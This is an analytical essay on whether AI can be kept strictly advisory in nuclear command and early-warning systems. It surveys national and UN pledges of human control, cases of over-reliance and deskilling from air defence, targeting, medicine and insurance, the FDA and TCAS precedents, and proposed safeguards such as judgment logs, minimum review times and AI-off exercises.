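In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to design an AI that would resist this pressure. Their "Scientist AI" has no goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail's output takes effect without a human decision, so engineers can break an advisory-only rule even with an AI that has no goals if they let its output control another system.

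### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet lists pledges of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The wording varies widely. India has promised that decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control, and Britain has promised to keep "human political control" of its weapons whatever AI it uses. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

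The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made the broadest American promise, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but left out the phrase "all actions critical to". A government could satisfy the literal wording of the new promise with one person somewhere in the process, while the 2022 version calls for a person at every critical step. The new promise may still be meant to cover just as much.

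President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on much less in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on November 19, found it unclear whether either country had followed up. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen that same day and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the part of their statement that the Research Service quotes does not mention AI.

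The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the working of weapon systems, the validation of orders, or the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. The part on validating orders would cover a fake-voice detector if officers relied on it to confirm who had given an order. The same section supports using AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that it allows AI in early warning. For fiscal 2027, the Congressional Research Service lists proposed reports and briefings on nuclear risk reduction, but none specifically about AI.

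The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems that include AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea all voted no, and according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-weapon state supported it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

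Diplomats tried again in May 2026 at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) recounts that a proposal on human control of nuclear command had unusually broad support at first, but Russia called it unnecessary and the text disappeared. Sethi and Samudra suspect that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. The proposal would have had little effect even if it had survived, because the conference ended without an agreed document.

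On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons warned about AI in command and early warning systems and called for human control. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting.

| Text | What humans must control | Early warning | Planning |
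|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably covered | Probably covered when staff present options, unclear before that |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Human action in executing the president's decisions | Not covered, and Congress welcomes some AI | Not covered, and Congress welcomes some AI |
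| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not named | Not named |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably covered | Probably covered when staff present options |
| Ban-treaty declaration, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Named as a source of risk | Not named in the published accounts |

None of these texts amounts to an advisory-only rule. A state could comply with all of them and still require officers to accept whatever the AI reported. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) proposes that future talks specify how much human control each use requires and set clear red lines. Talks have not yet reached that stage, and the Arms Control Association's fact sheet finds no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

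### Four ways the rule erodes

American Patriot air-defence crews had too little time to make decisions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the US Army trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

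Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), that battery was in automatic mode, so ordering the launchers ready was enough to make the system fire. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion and, as far as anyone could tell, hit them all, but two of the 11 targets they hit were friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, while the crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft, which flew some 41,000 sorties.

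An AI can also produce more advice than people can review. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people by risk, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said reviews took about 20 seconds per person and often only confirmed that the target was male, even though the army believed the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts had to check against other intelligence.

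If the officers' account is right, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, at about 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than 12,000 hours. There were too many names to review properly, so human approval was still required but was a very weak check.

The American military now works at a similar scale. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes, and used AI to analyse possible targets. That figure does not show how many of the targets an AI proposed or how long anyone spent checking them. Nuclear war plans contain far fewer targets, and planners have more time in peacetime, but a demand for new options within minutes would create the same pressure. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear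 War* (2026) reports that Admiral Correll of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The command also has conventional duties, so his statement does not establish that AI already shapes nuclear plans.

People may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an AI's advice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

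The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The clinics carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. If the AI was responsible, a decline of this size within three months is worrying for warning officers, who might use a tool for years between real emergencies. Laboratory studies of reliance last only minutes or hours, too short a time to detect this kind of loss.

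Finally, managers can erode an advisory-only rule. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported on an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimated how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's projections, and later tightened this to 1 per cent. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and did not make decisions about coverage.

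One per cent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to a manager's average, anyone who gave one patient an extra week had to cut a week from other patients' stays. The case managers could still disagree with the algorithm, but they could lose their jobs for it. A missile-warning centre could create the same problem without an explicit target, for instance by investigating every officer who overrules the AI and none who agree with it.

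### The independent-review test in medicine

American regulators apply a version of the advisory-only rule to medical software. Under a 2016 law, software that makes recommendations to doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets them "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on its output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the maker to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed.

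Software that analyses medical images or signals from a patient's body does not qualify, however well it explains its output. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify either, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Software that does not qualify can still be sold, but it has to meet the rules for medical devices.

By analogy, a tool that predicts when missiles need maintenance could pass, because a technician has time to look at the records behind its advice. A tool that assesses missile warnings would fail on two counts, because it analyses sensor signals and its users have only minutes. It would then need formal approval, which learned software cannot yet get at the highest criticality levels.

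The FDA judges software by what it enables and what its maker intends, so a product can pass even if busy doctors never open the explanation. A nuclear version of the test should avoid this weakness. The FDA has also loosened its test. Its 2022 guidance favoured software that offered a list of options over software that gave a single answer. In January 2026 it announced that it would generally not enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. Showing one recommendation is convenient for doctors and often reasonable, but it leaves them with no alternative on the screen to compare.

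### When pilots must obey the machine

Making advice binding is sometimes safer. On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were heading toward each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS told its pilots to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

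German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, except in a few cases, such as when obeying would stall the aircraft.

To see why this rule makes sense, let *q* be the chance that an alarm is correct, *i* the share of correct alarms that people would ignore if they had a choice, and *c* the share of false alarms they would catch. Let *L* be the harm from ignoring a correct alarm and *F* the harm from obeying a false one. Making the advice binding reduces the expected harm if:

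*q* × *i* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *c* × *F*

Suppose that only one TCAS alarm in ten is necessary, and that pilots with a choice would ignore 10 per cent of the necessary alarms and 90 per cent of the unnecessary ones. These invented figures are deliberately unfavourable to TCAS. The left side is 0.01 × *L* and the right side is 0.81 × *F*, so binding advice is better if a collision is more than 81 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. It clearly is, because a collision can kill hundreds of people, while an unnecessary manoeuvre usually changes altitude by only a few hundred feet.

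Obeying a false nuclear warning could start a nuclear war. Ignoring a correct one would also be terrible, but it could not plausibly be 81 times worse, especially since submarines at sea could still retaliate later. Every past warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States has been false, so there is no evidence that *q* is high.

TCAS resembles nuclear warning mainly in the shortage of time, and it has other advantages that a warning tool lacks. It only has to track the positions of two aircraft, and it gets the other aircraft's data directly from that aircraft's transponder. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, whereas an adversary has a strong reason to mislead a warning system. TCAS also runs fixed, certified rules, which engineers can test against huge numbers of simulated encounters and real flight records.

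One lesson from Überlingen does apply to warning centres. They should decide in advance which source takes priority when two disagree. If an AI reports an attack and the separate radar display shows nothing, officers should already know that the AI's report cannot override the radar.

### Whether leaders would ever defer

AI Frontiers argues that these worries are misplaced because no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. Leaders rarely lack confidence, and voters would punish anyone who proposed it. Authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI in nuclear decisions.

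This argument is persuasive against a scenario in which a president knowingly obeys an AI, but much weaker against influence the president cannot see. A leader who despises AI may still choose from options that staff prepared with AI, after hearing a warning that AI helped to assess. The leader would then be following their own judgment, but AI would have helped to form it. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out more creative solutions.

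AI Frontiers itself provides some evidence for the concern. It reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online, and predicts that AI will make misperception in a crisis more likely. Self-confidence would not protect a leader from such misperception, and might make a false belief harder to correct.

### Making the rule checkable

A promise to keep AI advisory is worth more if inspectors can check whether people are keeping it. One proposal is for each officer to log a judgment before seeing the AI's, and a final one afterwards. If officers' first judgments differed from the AI's in 8 per cent of cases but their final ones in only 0.1 per cent, they would be deferring to the AI almost every time they disagreed with it. The log would not show whether they were right to defer, so supervisors would also need to plant known errors.

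Logs can discourage disagreement if managers use them to single out people who disagree, as the insurance case suggests. Recording agreement should therefore take as much work as recording disagreement. Managers also should not set a target for disagreement, because officers could meet it by raising trivial objections.

Minimum review times limit volume more directly. If officers must spend at least ten minutes on each item, ten officers working eight hours can approve at most 480 items a day, however many the AI produces. This removes the incentive to rush, although some officers would wait for the time to run out without thinking about the item.

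Officers may have less than ten minutes in a missile alert. The safest rule would then be to exclude the AI's assessment from the evidence whenever nobody has had time to check it. This rule would sometimes discard a correct warning, though officers would still have their ordinary displays. It also fits the view in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) that AI should create more time for decisions and should not be a reason to rush them.

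Higgins also wants warning systems to remain usable without AI, which calls for regular exercises with the AI switched off. These would maintain officers' skills and expose any dependence on the tool. They are less useful for measuring a gradual decline. The Polish study needed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI to detect a fall of six percentage points. If officers reached the right assessment in three-quarters of 50 exercises a year, their success rate would have to change by about 17 percentage points between years to be distinguishable from chance. Exercises should therefore be frequent, and a good result should offer only limited reassurance.

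A fourth safeguard is to limit what the advice may contain. A warning tool could report that two satellites had detected heat and no radar had confirmed a missile, but it would not be allowed to recommend an alert level or a response. Software can enforce this limit easily if the tool fills in a fixed form, but less easily if it writes free text. The limit would remove the most direct pressure on an officer, but not the subtler effects of how the tool ranks and filters information. A probability can also work as a recommendation, since few officers would treat "99 per cent likely to be an attack" as neutral.

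*Arms Control Today* proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These would enforce the rule's first condition, that no machine acts directly on the output, but would not stop an officer from always agreeing with it.

A government could apply all these measures to its own forces and let independent inspectors examine the logs, but proving compliance to a rival is much harder. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with a Cold War treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for an AI system, and a nuclear-armed state would be very unlikely to show an adversary logs of how its officers respond to missile warnings.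 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore suggests that states also limit themselves without waiting for a verifiable agreement.
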